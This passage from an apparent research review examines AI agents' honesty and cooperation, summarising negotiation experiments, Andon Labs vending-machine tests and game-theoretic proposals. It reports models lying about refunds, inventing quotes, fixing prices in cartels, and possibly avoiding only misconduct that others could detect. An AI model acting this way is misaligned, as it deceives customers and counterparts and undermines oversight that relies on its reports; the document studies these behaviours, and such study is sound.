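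Many people would also invent an excuse here, and few would blame them. The agents misled others to protect the person they worked for, which is a respectable motive. Agents that negotiate on someone's behalf will often have this motive, so training them to be loyal and discreet may make them less honest with everyone else.

### Training for profit

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) examines what happens to honesty when a language model learns to make money. In the experiment, models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The seller has a lowest acceptable price and the buyer has a higher maximum, so a deal can always benefit both. In each of up to six rounds, both name a price and send a message. Once the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of their two prices.

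In some trials, one agent knew both limits and the other knew only its own. Another model, GPT-5.2, rated the informed agent's honesty about its limit. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true claims, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant full helpfulness even against the agent's own interest.

With no extra training, all five models scored between 1.0 and 1.3 when they were the better-informed side. It did them little good. When a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller knew both limits, it got 29 per cent of the gains from trade, and the buyer, who knew less, got 70 per cent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think that informed agents gave ground to the ambitious offers of partners who didn't know how far they could go. (Elsewhere they attribute the price gaps to the uninformed agents' credulity, which is hard to square with those agents getting the better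 price.)

They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its share of the gains. The ranges in the table cover two training methods.

| Role trained | Change in price, as a share of the gains from trade | Change in honesty score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Seller | +0.35 to +0.47 | down by as much as 0.72 |
| Both, neither knowing the other's limit | +0.15 to +0.23 | seller −0.24 to −0.43, buyer +0.02 to −0.12 |

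With one of the methods, the trained seller pushed the average price above what the goods were worth to the buyer. When a single model learned both roles by playing against itself, it closed fewer deals than before. In trials where one side knew more than the other, the two together lost up to 14 per cent of the possible gains.

The trained model may have earned the extra money by bargaining harder rather than by lying. In the example that Miceli-Barone and colleagues give, it sent much the same bland pleasantries as the original model and gained by naming tougher prices. The judge saw those prices, so the lower scores may partly reflect hard bargaining. The agents also dealt with each other only once, and a model trained on repeated dealings might learn that lying loses it business. The experiment still shows that honesty can decline without anybody rewarding dishonesty.

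Instructions to make a profit can have a similar effect without further training. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run simulated vending-machine businesses, sometimes in competition with one another. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, its post on one of these tests, reports that three earlier Claude models had formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. One was Claude Opus 4.6, although Anthropic (2026) had assessed that model's honesty in its system card, the developer's report on its tests of a model. Opus 4.8 did not lie but still fixed prices, though less often.

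The improvement didn't last. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers. It also broke 11 truces with its competitors, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one.

But honesty can be profitable. In another of Andon Labs' contests, GPT-5.5 quoted real prices, refunded every customer and still earned more than Opus 4.7, which did neither. How much profit an agent loses by being honest depends partly on the market. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) therefore looks for penalties that a marketplace operator could impose, since the operator controls the incentives even if it can't change the models.

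### Letting others know who is honest

Frank argued that honest people can last if others can recognise them. An AI agent could try to recognise an honest partner by questioning it, studying its record or relying on its developer's promises.

Questioning works only if the partner's answers are already trustworthy. Li and colleagues could rely on a denial from their model because they had trained it. The original GPT-4.1 gave the same denial every time it had something to hide. An agent that can't tell which of the two models it is questioning therefore learns little from a denial.

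A track record is harder to fake. Suppose that half the agents in a market never lie and the other half lie in one report out of ten. If somebody checks 22 of an agent's reports and finds them all true, the probability that it is honest rises from one half to

1 / (1 + 0.9²²),

or 91 per cent. After 44 true reports, it is 99 per cent. A thousand copies of one model could build up such a record very quickly.

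A model's record of honesty covers only reports that somebody could check, but cooperation with hidden contributions depends on reports that nobody can check. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that lied and colluded but wouldn't commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The post speculates that the model chose which acts to refuse by how easily others could detect them, not by how much harm they did. Such a model would have an excellent record on checked reports but deserve little trust on the rest. Developers also replace their models every few months, and the Claude models showed that a successor can be less honest than the model that earned the reputation.

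Agents may also trust the wrong evidence. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, the computer scientist Emanuel Tewolde describes experiments that gave agents a score for how similar a partner's decisions were to their own. Agents generally cooperated more when the score was higher, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful test or was arbitrary. They might also trust a worthless certificate of honesty as readily as a reliable one.

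Public commitments by developers could help. In the nearest existing proposal, Lukas Finnveden suggests that AI companies publish a policy on honesty towards models, because a model offered a deal has good reason to doubt it. Companies routinely deceive models in tests and control much of what models see.

Under one draft of such a policy, a company promises not to deceive its models in any text it places between two special markers. It would use the markers rarely, when a model might otherwise distrust something important. The promise covers all such text except pretraining data and tests of models that the company has trained to expect false statements between the markers. Public discussion of the policy would leave evidence that a model could find and the company would struggle to fake. The company could also sign a contract to pay penalties if it broke its promise.

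This draft doesn't require any model to be honest. A developer could make a similar promise about what its agents tell other agents, perhaps for messages sent through a particular channel. The promise alone would be cheap talk, because the developer of a lying model could make it too. Penalties would give the developer something to lose by breaking the promise, but only if somebody discovered the lie.

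### Enough honest agents

In the partnership model, honest agents keep cooperating only if the discount factor is at least *c*/(*hb*), where *c* is what an agent loses by cooperating, *b* is what its partner gains, and *h* is the share of honest agents. Suppose that cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, and that the discount factor is 0.8 because there is an 80 per cent chance of another round. The honest share then has to be at least 1 / (0.8 × 2), or 62.5 per cent.

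The share of honest agents can change suddenly because copies of a model have the same disposition. If three developers each supply a third of the agents and two of them train honest models, 67 per cent of agents are honest, which is just enough to sustain cooperation. If one of the two then releases a version that lies, the honest share drops to 33 per cent. Honest agents then stop cooperating, even with partners that are still honest. If agents could verify which developer a partner came from, the honest ones could keep cooperating with one another.

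Honest agents also have to withdraw from partners who admit to defecting. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how models respond to defection. The researchers had six models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, and told them to maximise their own points. In single rounds, all the models except the older GPT-4o almost always defected.

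In one version of the experiment, the models met new partners each round and could see how those partners had behaved before. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers who had no record. This gives an agent only a weak reason to keep cooperating.

The models in this experiment saw true records, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat a confession. They might forgive it because it was honest, which would remove the reason to contribute. If they punished it, training for profit would tend to teach agents not to confess.

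### Mechanisms that work without honesty

*CoopEval* mainly compares ways of making cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. Under repetition, agents keep the same partner and see the last three rounds. Under reputation, they change partners but see each new partner's recent record and, in a fuller version, the records of that partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, an agent can delegate its move to a third party, which follows a plan that everyone can read and that depends on who else delegates. Under contracts, agents agree on payments that depend on their moves. The agents themselves propose and vote on the mediators and contracts.

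In the table, a score of 0 corresponds to the payoff from universal defection and 1 to the payoff from universal cooperation. The last column shows the score after simulated selection, in which models that earn more gradually replace the others.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
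| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms except the simpler form of reputation let patient enough agents reach, in equilibrium, any outcome that is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the original game. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, and models may not find the better one. Tewolde suspects that contracts did well because they state the changed incentives openly, while agents relying on reputation have to work out what the history means. He also warns that the experiment tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, so other versions might rank differently.

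Selection favoured cooperation in *CoopEval*, but it favoured liars in the partnership model. The difference is that agents in *CoopEval* couldn't misreport their moves. Honesty about moves is redundant when everyone can see them, but when moves are hidden, repetition, reputation and contracts all need accurate reports, which honest agents could supply.

An honesty preference could help a contract sustain cooperation when the contract relies on the agents' own reports. In the prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval*, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both agents sign a contract under which an agent who admits to defecting pays 2 to a partner who reports cooperating. An honest agent who defects against a cooperator is then left with 1, when cooperating would have earned 2. The agent could keep all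 3 by denying the defection, but it does better to cooperate if it would give up more than 1 to avoid lying.

A liar still defects and denies it, leaving an honest partner with 0. If the share of honest agents is *h*, an honest agent who signs expects 2*h*, compared with 1 if nobody signs and everyone defects, so signing is worthwhile if more than half of agents are honest. The partnership model would require 62.5 per cent of agents to be honest, given these payoffs and an 80 per cent chance of another round. The contract lowers the requirement because it gives honest agents a reason to cooperate now, even if they don't care about later rounds.

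Mediation needs no reports about actions, because the mediator makes the moves itself. It would still need honest reports about hidden types, such as how hard an agent finds its share of the work. The agents in *CoopEval* all knew one another's payoffs, so the experiment left this problem out.

### When some claims can be checked

In many markets, a buyer can check only some of what a seller says. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, built a game called MixTalk to study such cases. A sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and half of these facts are checkable. The sender decides which facts to mention and whether to describe them truthfully. The receiver pays for each check, can make only a few, and then estimates all the facts. If a fully reliable check contradicts the sender, the sender incurs a penalty.

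The table shows how five models behaved as senders in the smaller version of the game. The first two columns measure how far their claims were from the truth, and the third measures how much they left out. All three are weighted by how much each fact mattered to the sender.

| Sender | Distortion of checkable facts | Distortion of uncheckable facts | Omission | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
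| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

GPT-4.1-mini made no false statements, though it left out about half of what mattered. It earned only 0.06 less than the best sender and more than Gemini, which did make false statements. It was the only one of the five models that didn't reason before answering, so it is hard to tell whether its behaviour reflects honesty or just less skill at deceiving.

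Mahmud and colleagues then changed the rules for one pair of models. Without checks, the sender made up far more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped lying but left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were best with these automatic checks and worst with no checks.

An honesty preference would add most for facts that can't be checked, since three of the four models that lied distorted those facts more than checkable ones. It would add little for facts that are easy to check. Neither checks nor a dislike of lying prevents agents from leaving facts out.

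### Programs that can read one another

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) ask what selfish agents could achieve without a trusted third party if they could prove private facts to one another and read the programs that will act for them. Such agents would be far more transparent than people.

Being able to prove a fact doesn't always secure cooperation. In one example, a country offers to divide a territory with its neighbour without knowing how strong the neighbour's army is. If it underestimates a strong neighbour, it offers too little and they go to war. The neighbour could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover where its defences are weak, and the first country could use this for a surprise attack. The neighbour therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries go to war.

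What the neighbour needs is a way to disclose its strength only to a country that has committed itself not to exploit what it learns. The proposed arrangement works as follows:

1. The agents have a plan that says what each should do for every combination of private facts.
2. Each agent learns its own facts and submits a program to act for it.
3. Each program examines the others. If they will all disclose their facts and follow the plan, it does the same.
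4. If one program won't, the rest disclose their facts to one another but not to that program, and they act to hold its payoff down.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents can reach any feasible outcome this way, including any efficient one, if it gives each agent an expected payoff at least as high as the others could hold it down to. The plan doesn't have to be incentive compatible, because agents can't make false reports even when they would gain from them. If reports were unprovable, it would have to be, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that in some cases no efficient plan is.

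Step 3 could loop forever, because each program's choice depends on what the others will do. The simplest solution, from earlier work by Caspar Oesterheld, is for a program to cooperate unconditionally with a small probability *ε* and otherwise do whatever its counterpart would do against it. Each program simulates the other, which simulates the first, until one of them cooperates unconditionally. Every program earlier in the chain then cooperates too, because it copies the one it simulated.

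With private facts, the programs also have to stop at the same point, so DiGiovanni and Clifton have them draw on a shared source of random numbers. The occasional unconditional cooperation leaves them slightly open to exploitation. A cheat can gain at most

*u* × [1/(1 − *ε*)² − 1],

where *u* is the largest payoff available in the game. With *ε* = 0.01, that is about 2 per cent of *u*.

No current AI system or human institution is this transparent, as DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge. An agent would have to prove that the program it shows is the one that controls it. Showing the program might also reveal private facts stored in it, so DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the agents could inspect one another inside a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. In a neural network, a commitment may be spread over millions of numbers, and agents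 from different developers may be unable to read one another's commitments.

Honesty would be redundant among agents that met all these requirements, but it could make the requirements less strict. If the first country knew that its neighbour didn't lie, the neighbour could say how strong its army was without letting anyone in or revealing its weak points. The first country would have to verify a single disposition instead of a whole program, although that disposition would have to be strong enough to resist the temptation to bluff about a war.

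### Honest agents as conspirators

Cooperation among agents can harm everyone else, as it does when firms in a cartel share honest sales reports. In Andon Labs' tests, Opus 4.8 no longer lied about refunds but still fixed prices. GPT-5.5 dealt honestly with suppliers and customers but also joined price cartels.

Dishonesty between agents can protect the public when they would otherwise collude. Opus 5 at one point recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but TechRepublic reports that it later proposed similar arrangements. It also broke 11 truces, which made it an unreliable cartel partner. If its developer had made it more likely to keep agreements with competitors and changed nothing else, its customers would probably have paid more. Tewolde therefore argues that tests of cooperation should assess who benefits and who is harmed.

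An agent that is honest only with its partners is well suited to colluding with them, but if it also answers a regulator's questions truthfully, its partners have to expect that it will expose them. Li and colleagues trained a model that revealed aims its instructions told it to hide, so developers may be able to train agents that are honest with regulators too, though a company that profits from a cartel has no reason to want one.
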